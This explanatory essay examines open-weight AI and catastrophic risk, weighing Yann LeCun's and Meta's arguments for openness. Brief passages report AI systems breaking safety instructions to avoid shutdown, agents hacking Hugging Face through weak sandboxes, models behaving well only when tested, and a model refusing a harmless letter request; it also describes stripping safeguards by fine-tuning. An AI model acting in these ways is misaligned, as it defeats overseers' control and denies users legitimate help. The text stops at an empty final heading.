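# Open-Source Beliefs and Attitudes to Catastrophic AI Risk among Developers in the United States, France and China

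## Open-weight models, catastrophic risk and the open-source case

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose developer has published its weights, the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine what output the model produces from a given input. Anyone can download, run and alter such a model. ChatGPT and most other well-known AI services run on closed models, which outsiders can use only through the developer's own service or a partner's. Since 2023, companies in the United States, France and China have published the weights of models that come close to the best closed ones, and some of their leaders argue that doing so is safer for the world as well as good for business. Critics reply that a sufficiently capable model could help someone cause mass death, and that nobody can take back a model once it is published.

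### What publishing the weights allows

Training is the expensive part of making a model. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on general-purpose AI. Training produces the model's weights, which can be copied. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines without paying to train it, and can keep sensitive data there too. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on their own examples, to improve it at legal drafting, for example, or in a language the developer neglected. The developer cannot cut off their access, and governments care about this because it supports AI sovereignty, a country's ability to run and adapt AI without depending on foreign companies.

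The same access lets people remove safeguards. Developers train models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with a weapon, and fine-tuning can undo that training. The developer of a closed model can also filter inputs and outputs, watch for abuse and ban accounts, but these defences are part of the service around the model and do not cover a privately run copy. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that one skilled team can strip the safeguards and publish the altered version for people who could not do it themselves. Licences offer little protection. Meta's terms forbade military use of its models, yet Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, cite allegations of Chinese military use.

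A company can release a closed model's weights at any time, but it cannot withdraw them once others have copies. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, can delete a model's page, which stops many casual users but does not remove copies on private disks. The developer of a closed model can also fix a flaw for every user at once, while the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a corrected version, and users can keep the old one. So a developer deciding whether to release a model's weights has to judge what strangers might later do with the model, perhaps using methods that do not exist yet.

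Releasing a model's weights is also not enough to make it open source. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, now has an Open Source AI Definition, whose first full version took two years to write, according to InfoQ's *OSI Releases New Definition for Open Source AI* (2024). Under this definition, users must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. They must also receive the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, though some of the data itself may stay private. Ordinary open-source software has no such data requirement. OpenForum Europe, a think tank, says the difference arises because people can read source code but not a model.

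Few well-known models pass. Slides from the OSPO Alliance (2025), a network of open-source offices, list Meta's Llama and Mistral's Mixtral as failing and OLMo, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, as passing. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights and training methods for its R1 model but not the training data (Smith, Patel and colleagues, *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*, 2026). Even so, developers often say "open source" when they mean open weights. The distinction matters for safety because outsiders who have only the weights can test a model and examine its internals but cannot check what it was trained on.

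### Misuse, loss of control and concentration of power

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, the collapse of vital systems or a lasting loss of human control. Some lists are broader. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) includes correlated bias and damage to democratic processes among its factors for "significant, severe, or catastrophic" harm. Two companies that both say they are concerned about severe risk may therefore mean different things.

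The most direct route to catastrophe is misuse, in which a person deliberately does harm with a model's help, above all with biological weapons or cyberattacks. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), advanced models found many previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers within a few weeks of testing. One flaw, in the security-minded operating system OpenBSD, had survived for 27 years and let a remote attacker crash a machine with two malformed packets. Such discoveries help both defenders and attackers, and the developers responded by limiting access to selected organisations. A developer cannot limit access this way once it has published a model's weights, and the panel rates such a developer's ability to mitigate misuse as "almost none". Developers of closed models have the greatest ability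 on the panel's scale, but the panel calls even that "currently insufficient". Disputes about misuse therefore often concern marginal risk, which is the risk that publishing a model adds to what closed models, existing open models and other tools already allow.

Loss of control means that AI systems act against human interests and people cannot stop or correct them. In laboratory tests, AI systems have broken their safety instructions to avoid shutdown, and the United Nations panel finds no reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous ones. It is unclear how much open weights affect this risk. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks that openness worsens because no substantial evidence shows that it belongs there, and they say they will add it if such evidence appears. Some of them work for Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes weights, so the omission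 also suits their employer's interests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also treats loss of control and open-weight safety as separate problems.

The danger open-source advocates raise most readily is concentration of power, meaning control of advanced AI by a few companies, governments or individuals. There is evidence for their concern. The United Nations panel found that the United States holds 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China holds 15%, and that private firms produced 91% of notable models in 2025. The panel warns that such concentration could enable authoritarian capture. Publishing weights gives more people access to the models, but not to the chips needed to train the next ones.

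Releasing model weights therefore plausibly reduces one danger while increasing another. The views of a developer's leaders on openness depend largely on which danger they fear more.

### From free software to the 2023 joint statement

The belief that openness protects people is older than modern AI and began as a moral position. The GNU Project's *What is Free Software?* calls a program free if its users may run it for any purpose, study and change it, and share both the original and their changed versions. Without those freedoms, the developer controls the program and, through it, the users, which makes the program "an instrument of unjust power". Two parts of this doctrine are hard to reconcile with AI safety. Only the user's purpose counts, so a developer's licence that forbids weapons work would not qualify as free. The freedoms must also be permanent and irrevocable to be real, but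 safety researchers regard that irrevocability as the main hazard of releasing weights.

In 1997, the programmer Eric Raymond made a more practical argument while trying to explain why Linux, an operating system built in public by volunteers, worked so well. Its founder, Linus Torvalds, treated users as fellow developers and sometimes released new versions more than once a day. In *Release Early, Release Often*, Raymond summarized the lesson as a law: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." He argued that more users test a program in more ways and bring different tools to the problem, and that those who submit fixes usually understand what they are fixing. They can also debug in parallel with little coordination.

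Both strands appear in Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, published in October 2023. President Biden issued an executive order on AI and Britain held its AI Safety Summit that same week, which Mozilla's *A Third Way on AI* (2023) called an important moment in the debate. The signatories conceded that people can abuse open models but said the same is true of proprietary ones. They called the idea that only tight proprietary control can prevent society-scale harm "naive at best, dangerous at worst". They did not name biological weapons or loss of control.

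The statement drew 1,821 signatures. Signatories included Yann LeCun and Joelle Pineau of Meta; Arthur Mensch, Charles Gorintin and Cédric O of Mistral; and France's digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot. None of the 82 names at the head of the list belongs to a Chinese AI developer. The signatories acknowledged that they held different views on how developers should manage and release open-source AI, so a signature shows little more than general sympathy for openness. Maria Ressa, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate, also signed, and she now co-chairs the United Nations panel that gave a bleak rating to what open-weight developers can do about misuse. The two positions are compatible, since someone can favour openness in general and still think the safeguards on open models are too easy to remove.

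### Four claims

Since then, supporters of open source have based their case on four claims. A person can hold any one of them without the others.

1. Outside scrutiny makes technology safer. The signatories of the joint statement assert this outright. Independent researchers with the weights can check a company's account of its own model, attack it with the tools that real attackers have, and study internals that a paid service hides. The analogy with Linux is looser than it looks, though. Raymond's law depends on people reading code, and nobody can read weights in that way. The law also covers fixing as well as finding, and a fix for a published model reaches only those who want it.

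2. Wide distribution prevents dominance. In the joint statement this is mostly a point about markets: the wrong regulation, made in haste, can concentrate power and hurt competition. The balance-of-power argument goes further, and holds that many people with advanced AI will check one another, so that wide distribution is itself a safeguard. The market version could be true and this one false. Ten rival suppliers keep prices down, but ten holders of a dangerous capability do not obviously restrain each other. Even the market version has its doubters. Smith and colleagues observe that dominant firms can use selective openness to entrench their position while they profit from other people's contributions.

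3. Warnings of catastrophe are overstated and serve incumbents. This bundles a judgement about evidence with an accusation about motive, and a warning can suit a company and still be correct. The joint statement contains only a mild form of it. The usual support is historical. Mozilla's *Statement from Economists on the Importance of Open Source AI* recalls the politicians who feared that encryption would shelter criminals, and its signatories judge that the harm never came near the economic benefit of an open internet. They also grant that there is "vigorous debate" about whether wider access to AI creates new risks of malicious use. One reassuring precedent is thin evidence here, since encryption hides what people already know and a capable model may supply what they do not.

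4. Openness wins in the end. Tse and colleagues begin with a version of this, writing that open source became the foundation of modern software and that open weights are becoming the foundation of global AI. It is a forecast. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the lead of the best closed models at less than a year, which shows open models keeping up and does not show them winning. The forecast bears on safety all the same. If powerful models will spread whatever anyone does, a developer that holds one back gains the world some delay and little else. If the spread depends on the choices of a handful of companies, holding back counts for a good deal more.

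### The developers

Meta, the owner of Facebook, released its first Llama model to researchers in February 2023 and a version for commercial use that July. LeCun was its chief AI scientist at the time. Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023 and published its first model weights that September. Alibaba, the Chinese internet company, began publishing its Qwen models the same year. DeepSeek drew worldwide attention in January 2025 with R1, which performed comparably to OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks. Two more Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and Z.AI, publish the Kimi and GLM models. OpenAI, whose main models are closed, released gpt-oss in August 2025, its first open-weight models since 2019.

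### Statements, commitments and practice

Statements about risk from a developer's leaders are the easiest evidence to find and to produce, but the leaders may be speaking to regulators, customers or recruits. Smith and colleagues describe "open-washing", in which companies market a system as open to win over policymakers and consumers while withholding the parts outsiders would need to scrutinize it properly. They think companies often choose between open and closed release strategically, partly in response to their business models and regulatory pressure. These incentives don't make the beliefs insincere. A company that trails its rivals may benefit from giving its models away, and its founders may also believe in openness. Interviews alone will not separate the two motives.

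Commitments are somewhat better evidence of a company's attitudes, because others can hold the company to them. The most relevant kind is the safety framework, a developer's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Meta's framework covers cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, and commits the company not to release a model it rates as high risk and to stop developing one it rates as critical. Companies can also sign commitments in response to law. Mistral reportedly committed in 2025 to the European Union's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. At about the same time, Özcan and colleagues found that the only safety framework Mistral had published dealt with moderating users' inputs and included no further capability testing.

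Of the three, practice is the hardest to fake, but it is also often the hardest for outsiders to observe. Özcan and colleagues report that when Meta released its most advanced Llama models in 2025, it published no assessment of them against its own framework, which contained no promise to publish one. Meta may have run every test, but outsiders could not tell. The United Nations panel concludes more generally that assurance of safety rests largely on developers' goodwill. Z.AI, by contrast, cited dual-use risks and released its GLM-5.3 model in stages. It gave the model first to vetted security partners, then opened wider access, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This account comes from Tse and colleagues, who include Z.AI staff.

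A company may withhold a model's weights because the model is dangerous or because it is valuable, so even a well-documented decision can have two explanations. Decisions are most informative when a developer's professed beliefs conflict with its commercial interests.

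## Yann LeCun's case that openness is the safer path

Yann LeCun is the most prominent scientist to argue that publishing advanced AI makes the world safer. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI. Hinton and Bengio now worry deeply about where AI leads, but LeCun is not worried "at all" that it will wipe out humanity, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026).

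LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist, but nobody reported to him, as he told a conference in July 2025 (dig.watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025) has the transcript). He also had no technical influence on Llama, according to Unsupervised Learning's *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm* (2026). He did influence the decision to publish it, by his own account in a June 2026 talk at VivaTech, a Paris technology fair (summarized in French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*). He said Meta's leaders argued every week over whether to release the weights of Llama 2. He and Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, pressed hard for release, and Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, finally agreed and asked them how to do it.

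LeCun announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta, after it had drawn his research group into short-term work on language models and discussed restricting what the group published. He then founded Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI Labs), which he chairs. Oreskovic (2026) reported that it raised $1.03 billion from backers including Nvidia and Jeff Bezos's investment firm. AMI Labs is building an alternative to language models, so LeCun stands to gain if they disappoint. But he was already predicting that they would disappoint when he worked for Meta, which was building them, so the belief probably led to the investment. His views on openness, however, matched Meta's strategy, as Fortune (2023) pointed out.

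### Language models as stores of knowledge

LeCun's argument starts from the limits of large language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across most of the public text on the internet. In his view, this produces a system that stores facts and repeats them at the right moment without understanding the world they describe. He told TIME in January 2024 that these models can't really reason, can't plan beyond what their training covered and are "not a path towards human-level intelligence". He repeated most of this in a speech at the United Nations' Open Source Week in June 2026, which *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026) transcribes.

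LeCun has two technical reasons. One is that a language model runs through a fixed number of layers for each token, so a hard yes-or-no question gets no more computation than an easy one. People who face a hard question imagine several courses of action, predict where each leads and choose between them. To do this, a machine would need what LeCun calls a world model, which predicts the next state of the world from its present state and a proposed action. He concedes in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) that developers have added a kind of search, in which a language model generates many candidate answers and a second network picks the best. He calls this "very primitive" and no longer counts the combination as a pure language model.

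The other reason is that most human knowledge never reaches text. To support this, LeCun estimated in 2024 that a large model trains on 10 trillion tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. At his estimate of 20 megabytes a second through the optic nerve, the child has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes, fifty times as much as the model. By November 2026 he put both at about 10¹⁴ bytes, according to 杨 (2026) in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*. The gap closed because training sets had grown and he had cut his optic nerve figure tenfold. The comparison still shows that children learn from a different kind of data, but no longer that they learn from more of it.

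Video is also harder to predict than text. A model can give a probability to every word in its vocabulary, but nobody knows how to do that for every possible next frame. LeCun's alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), learns to discard details it cannot predict and predicts a simplified representation of the rest. He compares this to the ideal gas law, which gives the pressure of a gas without tracking its molecules.

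He bases his conclusion about safety on these limits. He told Knees and Holtermann (2026), in *The entire industry is digging the same trench*, that "I don't see them as dangerous" because he does not consider language models intelligent. In his view, a system that cannot plan will not take over, and a system that repeats public text gives a would-be bioterrorist little that a search engine would not. He made the bioweapons point in 2024 about the models of that time and added that future systems were "a different story", so he needs another argument for those.

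### Guardrails and jetliners

LeCun thinks that people who fear a machine takeover confuse intelligence with a wish to dominate. He told TIME that humans have that wish because they evolved as a social species with a hierarchy. Orangutans, which are not social, lack it, and an AI system would have it only if someone built it in. This argument answers one version of the fear, but it does not explain the laboratory tests in which AI systems broke their safety instructions to avoid shutdown, since a system may resist being switched off simply to finish a task.

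The systems LeCun wants to build would take a goal and a set of guardrails from their designers. They would use a world model to predict the result of each possible sequence of actions, then choose a sequence that reached the goal without breaking a guardrail. He argues that language models cannot predict the consequences of their actions, and Unsupervised Learning reports that he considers them "intrinsically unsafe". This seems to conflict with his view that they are not dangerous, but presumably he means that they are unreliable and too limited for their mistakes to be catastrophic.

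This is easier to accept for a chatbot than for agents, which act on real computers. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. LeCun told Forlini that the agents had done exactly what people asked and that the fault lay in "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the sealed environments in which developers test such systems. He called such incidents "totally preventable". He may well be right about the cause, but the failure happened at one of the best-funded laboratories in the world, and people who download an agent's weights will run it in whatever sandbox they build, or without one.

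LeCun expects AI to become safe the way jetliners did, through long and careful engineering. At the 2025 conference he compared the likelihood of serious harm to that of a jetliner accident. The moderator, Nicholas Thompson of *The Atlantic*, objected that governments regulate aviation heavily and AI hardly at all. According to dig.watch, LeCun admitted that designing guardrails that reliably prevent dangerous behaviour is "not a solved problem".

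Open release further weakens the comparison, because regulators can ground a faulty type of aircraft but can't recall a published model. A person with the weights and code of one of LeCun's planned systems could also presumably delete the guardrails and keep the planner.

LeCun makes a balance-of-power argument, which he sums up as "it's my good AI against your bad AI." If someone builds a harmful system, he argues, smarter and better-behaved ones will take it down, as police and armies do with dangerous people. TIME's interviewer replied that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which nobody would have in a world of open models. LeCun pointed to American gun ownership, where many people hold powerful weapons. Asked whether that was going well, he said that guns, his own example of widely shared force, were a much bigger danger to Americans than AI.

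LeCun also argues that if everyone publishes, the whole field advances faster and "the bad guys always trail behind". But publication gives the bad guys the same model on the same day as everyone else. Defenders would need some other advantage to stay ahead, such as more computing power or better organisation, and he does not show that these would be enough.

### The printing press

At the United Nations, LeCun compared limits on access to AI with limits on the printing press in the 15th century, and called them "medieval obscurantism". At VivaTech he said that the Catholic Church and the Ottoman Empire had resisted printing, which went on to bring mass literacy and the Enlightenment. He said language models likewise spread knowledge rather than generate it. He accepts that people will misuse them, but points out that email brought spam and scams and people dealt with those.

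LeCun defends openness even when doing so helps a competitor. In June 2026 the American government stopped foreigners from using Fable and Mythos 5, the newest models from Anthropic, which he often attacks. LeCun condemned the ban, though he also criticised American models for being closed. "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no," he said, according to TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026).

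LeCun also questions his opponents' motives. In 2023 he said that companies calling for AI licences wanted to suppress open-source rivals. In November 2026 he wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had always exaggerated the dangers so that governments would outlaw open models "and he would stay in control". Anthropic says it never sought a ban (Faisal's *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* (2026)). LeCun was responding to a video of Amodei telling Congress in 2023 that nobody can monitor or take back a model once its weights are public. Amodei's claim is true whatever his motives were. LeCun has also advised people not to listen to chief executives because they have a stake in the products they sell (Capacity's *‘Don’t listen to CEOs’* (2026)), but he has a stake too, as chairman of a company that is betting against language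 models.

LeCun's printing analogy depends on his first premise, that language models only store and repeat knowledge. A book passes on what its author knew, and the reader has to do the rest. If a language model does no more than that, it is much like a very good library, and restricting it is hard to defend. But the history of printing offers little guidance about a model that can discover things or carry out the steps a book leaves to its reader.

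### Who controls the assistants

LeCun does fear one political outcome, in which a handful of American and Chinese companies own every AI assistant. He told the United Nations audience that people already ask assistants questions they once took to a library, and that devices like the smart glasses he was wearing will keep an assistant with them all day. Nearly everything they learn will then pass through it. Since no assistant is free of bias, those companies' biases would reach everyone, which LeCun thinks would endanger democracy, human rights and linguistic diversity. He wants many different assistants for the same reason people want many newspapers. Most countries cannot afford to train a leading model, so he proposes an open one that each can adapt.

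This argument doesn't depend on language models being limited. If anything, it gets stronger as they improve and people rely on them more, which makes it the most robust part of his case.

LeCun also believes that open platforms will win in the end. In the late 1990s, a company that wanted a website bought proprietary machines and software from firms such as Sun Microsystems. Within a few years, cheap hardware and open-source software had replaced them. If the same happens in AI, concentration will mostly fade on its own unless a law prevents it, which may be why LeCun spends so much energy arguing against Amodei.

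Project Tapestry is his attempt to speed things up. He says he first tried to persuade Meta's leaders to take a leading part in such an effort, "but that didn't quite fly". The AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations, launched the project in 2026 with LeCun as chief science advisor. According to AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry*, each partner trains a copy of a shared model on its own computers, using data that never leaves them. It sends only the updated weights to a central hub, which merges all partners' updates and sends back an improved model. Each partner can then turn that model into a version it owns outright. Keeping the data local does not settle every privacy question, because a model can memorise what it trains on, a problem AI Alliance engineers list among the hard parts.

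The first results came on 1 September 2026, from four sites in India, Australia and the United States. Training did not fail when a site lost its connection. With the total amount of training held constant, halving the number of times the sites merged their weights made the result about a third worse. Unequal hardware was also a problem. The Indian site had more computing power than the Australian one, so it finished its data first and took in only a couple of its partner's updates.

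LeCun's plan depends on countries being able to give a shared model their own outlook. The most awkward result for him was that further training on culturally specific material changed how a model answered surveys about values, but did not significantly change how it behaved in open-ended use. The project aims to build a model that performs better than any other. It plans a small model by the end of 2026 and an attempt at a frontier model from summer 2027, if it finds the computing power, data and money. A board of representatives from the main contributors would govern the project. If it succeeded, they would face the same choice that Zuckerberg had with Llama 2, but over a far more capable model.

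### The limits of language models in 2026

LeCun made one exception in his speech to the United Nations, saying that language models are smart in mathematics and coding, where they "can invent new things a little bit". He explained that reasoning in these fields is tied to language, and that a computer can check whether a proof or a program is correct. A model can therefore make many attempts and learn from the ones that pass. He thinks AI can improve itself this way in almost no other field.

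Five months later, a language model helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed that was the most famous open problem in mathematics. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's model Claude and released the proof on 20 November 2026. Williams (2026) explains in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step. Independent mathematicians ran it through several proof-checkers the next day, and it passed.

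The proof fits LeCun's exception, because it is mathematics and a machine can check it. It therefore does not refute his view that language models are weak where no such check exists. The AI also had a great deal of human help. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, stresses in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026) that Alpöge guided the work for months. But these systems can now invent more than "a little bit", and LeCun's 2024 claim that they can only repeat roughly what they trained on is wrong. The proof also fits the printing press comparison poorly. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that mathematicians cannot yet follow it, so Claude cannot have been passing on something people already knew.

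The exception also covers cyberattacks. An attack on a computer system is a program that the attacker can test by running it, so it falls within the area where LeCun accepts that language models can invent. Biology supports his case better, since checking a result there usually requires a slow laboratory experiment.

Robots provide a test of the other half of his claim, that language models handle the physical world badly. He told the United Nations that these systems can pass the bar exam and yet "we don't have domestic robots". In November 2026, *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, put general-purpose language models in control of a simulated humanoid and set them ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised every task five times and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It was then tested on ten new scenes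 per task, with different rooms and lighting. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, succeeding in 61 of 100 test episodes.

Simulations leave out much of what makes the real world hard, and models score lower on real machines. The robotics company XDOF had the same model operate two-armed robots on 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. It succeeded 41.2% of the time, up from 19.6% for its predecessor two months earlier, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). It unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) finds that robots remain slow and most real-robot tasks unsolved. LeCun is right that nobody has a dependable domestic robot.

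His explanation for this is harder to defend. If language models were the wrong kind of system for the physical world, systems designed for robots should beat them, yet language models now rank first and second on Playground's index, ahead of every dedicated design. LeCun could reasonably answer that a model that controls a robot by writing code is using the one skill he already grants it. But that would mean coding skill carries over to physical tasks, and his argument assumes that it doesn't.

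In October 2026, LeCun and Randall Balestriero reported that a small model with well-chosen data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size (Cadot, 2026, *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve*). If the result holds up, it would show that LeCun's approach is far more efficient, but not where language models stop improving. He expects the industry to recognise by early 2027 that it needs a different approach.

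LeCun may also be right about the limits of language models, but that would do little to support his argument about safety. He said in 2025 that some system will reach human-level intelligence, but by then "we will not be able to call them LLMs anymore". Developers keep adding search, tools and images to language models, so his claim that pure ones are limited can remain true while the products become more capable. Someone deciding whether to publish a model's weights has to judge what that particular model can do, and can infer little about that from the limits of pure language models.

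## Meta's position from Llama to Muse

Meta has had to make that judgement for every model since Llama 2, and its decisions have changed. Zuckerberg still argues, as he did in 2024, that spreading advanced AI widely is the best protection against its dangers. But Meta now publishes the weights of some models and keeps its strongest ones closed.

### The Llama years

Zuckerberg set out his case for open models in a July 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He argued that openness reduces accidental harm because more people can examine the models. He thought governments and large companies could counter deliberate harm because they can run the same models on far more computers than a lone attacker can. He saw little point in hiding models from China, because he expected its spies to steal them anyway.

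Zuckerberg also had a business reason for releasing Llama. Because Meta earns most of its money from advertising, he wrote, "releasing Llama doesn't undercut our revenue" the way it would for companies that sell access to their models. *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models*, a 2025 news article, quotes this passage and adds that he took this view before Meta began to feel it was falling behind its competitors.

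Meta published its first safety framework, the Frontier AI Framework, in February 2025. It banned the release of models rated high-risk and the development of those rated critical. The main test for either rating was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, which is hard to meet because an attacker usually has other tools that would work. The framework also applied only to models more advanced than any that already existed, so if Meta trailed its rivals, it could release a very capable model that the rules didn't cover.

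In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had seen "glimpses" of its AI systems improving themselves, slowly but undeniably (The Decoder). He now expected superintelligence, meaning AI beyond human ability, and said it would raise new safety concerns. He said Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025). The warning came soon after Meta invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI, hired its founder, Alexandr Wang, and reorganised its AI work as Meta Superintelligence Labs.

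### Muse Spark stays closed

The new group's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026. Meta said it had rebuilt its methods over nine months and could now match Llama 4 Maverick, its previous model, with less than a tenth of the computing power (Fortune, 2026). Meta did not release the weights and offered selected customers a private preview of an API for the model. *Life After Llama* reports that this worried developers, many of whom had built projects on Llama.

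Meta did not at first cite safety as a reason for withholding Muse Spark's weights. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), which Meta published with the model, gave no reason for the decision. In it, Meta reported strong safeguards in every risk category it had measured and found that the model lacked the autonomy to escape human control.

Wang, by then Meta's chief AI officer, later told Bloomberg Tech that early in its training the model had set off warnings in several high-risk areas, "particularly around bio risk". According to telecomlive.in's *Meta’s highest paid employee Alexandr Wang ‘admits’ the company’s previous AI policy*, Meta could not safely contain those risks in an open release, and Wang said rival labs faced the same problem.

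His account is compatible with the reassuring April results because Meta's filters protect a model only while Meta runs it. The same model could therefore be acceptable as a service but too dangerous to publish.

There is also a commercial explanation. Once Meta wants businesses to pay for access to Muse Spark, giving the model away undercuts its revenue, so Zuckerberg's 2024 argument no longer applies. Meta also needed to catch up with its competitors. Core Memory's podcast *Meta's AI Chief On AI Beef, New Models And Life With Zuck* (2026) introduced Wang as the man Zuckerberg had chosen to rescue a company that was fading in the AI race. Even so, Wang's statement is the clearest case of a Meta leader citing catastrophic risk as a reason to withhold weights, and it broke with the company's tradition of releasing them.

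### The balance-of-power argument

Zuckerberg restated his beliefs on 10 August 2026 in a long essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He finds it surprising that so many people who build AI talk of doom, and he rejects the idea that the only safe path is to concentrate power in a few hands. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People want incompatible things. No technique can align one AI system with everybody's values, so a single superintelligence would have to put some people's values ahead of others'.

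2. People and institutions with competing interests check one another, as they do in democracies and markets.

3. A powerful capability does harm when one party holds it alone, and does good when everyone holds it.

4. The police, the military and other defenders will have more computing power than criminals, and sometimes better models, so they will get more out of the same technology.

5. The safest course is therefore to give everyone a superintelligence that follows its user's goals. The most dangerous is for leading labs to train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

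Zuckerberg supports the third premise with two thought experiments. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when wrong on the merits. If everyone had one, Zuckerberg expects trials would be fairer than they are today, when one side often has more skill and money than the other. Similarly, a single person with superintelligent hacking ability could break into almost any system. If everyone had that ability, people would use it to find and repair flaws in their own systems, making all systems more secure.

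The fourth premise shows that Zuckerberg does not always want an even balance. He writes that defenders "must always have a greater balance of power and resources" than the people they keep in check. LeCun's "good AI against your bad AI" has the same structure, although LeCun doubts language models will ever become superintelligent and Zuckerberg expects superintelligence within a few years.

The conclusion is about access, which Meta can give people without giving them weights. Much of Meta's essay describes such a service, a personal agent that works around the clock, with a free version for billions of people and an auction for those who want to buy more computing power. Zuckerberg calls open source an important force against centralisation, but he promises only that Meta "will resume releasing some open source models soon". For anyone who shares LeCun's worry about a few companies owning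 every assistant, a free agent from Meta is a poor substitute for a model they can run themselves, because Meta would still own the agent.

### What the essay says about particular dangers

Zuckerberg accepts that the AI abilities that help scientists design drugs could also help someone design a harmful compound. He asks for humility about how likely this is, because there are few precedents. He argues that people have been able to make dangerous compounds for decades but have rarely caused serious harm with them, perhaps because cyberattacks are more profitable. He wants labs to keep reducing the risk in their models, but he puts more weight on government. He thinks it should speed up the approval of new treatments and control the physical materials, which he considers easier than controlling knowledge.

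If harmful examples begin to appear, he says, "we should adjust our strategy". That approach is reasonable for a service that Meta can change quickly, but it works much less well for published weights, which Meta could not recall. It is also less cautious than the approach Wang had described for Muse Spark, where Meta acted on test results without waiting for harm.

On cybersecurity, Zuckerberg points out that companies dealing with recent security incidents, such as Hugging Face, relied on open models to patch flaws. He concedes that critical systems need help before everyone gets the strongest models. He proposes that labs give the government intermediate checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training) and provide engineers to help use them. Officials could then find and fix weaknesses while training continued, so they would not need to delay the finished model. Zuckerberg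 wants to avoid such delays in most cases.

He treats existential risk as another problem of balance. In his view, many agents serving different people, and several labs whose models have different values, would keep any one system from taking over. Meta would therefore align each agent with its user's goals, within legal and safety limits. He complains that most labs instead use alignment to enforce their own values, and gives the example of a model that refused to help write a letter to a school's prospective parents on the grounds that standardised testing was unethical.

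He then argues that people will not adopt agents they distrust, so if billions of people use and scrutinise them, the alignment problem will have been solved. This conclusion is premature because users who can tell whether an agent planned a good holiday can't easily tell whether it would behave differently if it had more power or thought that nobody was checking. Meta's own safety framework lists models that behave well only when tested as one of the ways people might lose control.

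The essay is more candid about self-improving AI. Zuckerberg says that any lab that does not devote substantial computing power to it will fall behind. But he also imagines a self-improving system that learns to get 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt of power. If such a system began with 5% of the world's computing power, it would end up with about five times the effective capacity of everyone else combined and become the single superintelligence he fears.

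Zuckerberg proposes that companies committed to individual users should build enough capacity to stay competitive in self-improvement while giving the "significant majority" of it to people's own goals. On those numbers, though, a majority would not be enough. The balance would survive only if several labs made similar gains at about the same time, which he calls the simplest solution. Even then, he doubts that anyone can count on superintelligence to be benevolent without human direction. He wants labs to watch the system's objectives closely and coordinate if they see signs of harm.

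Zuckerberg refers to rivalry with China throughout the essay. He wants the United States to build data centres faster, keep its export controls on chips and avoid delaying American models, because he thinks even a month's delay could lose the country its lead. He makes an exception if the lead is longer than a few months, in which case "taking more time to mitigate new risks may lead to safer solutions".

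He opposes banning foreign open models and says American ones should beat them. To help them do so, he wants looser rules on training data and on distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Looser rules would help any company trying to catch up, including Meta. When Meta publishes the weights of a leading American model, Chinese developers get them too, a drawback he does not discuss in the essay.

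### What Meta must do before it publishes weights

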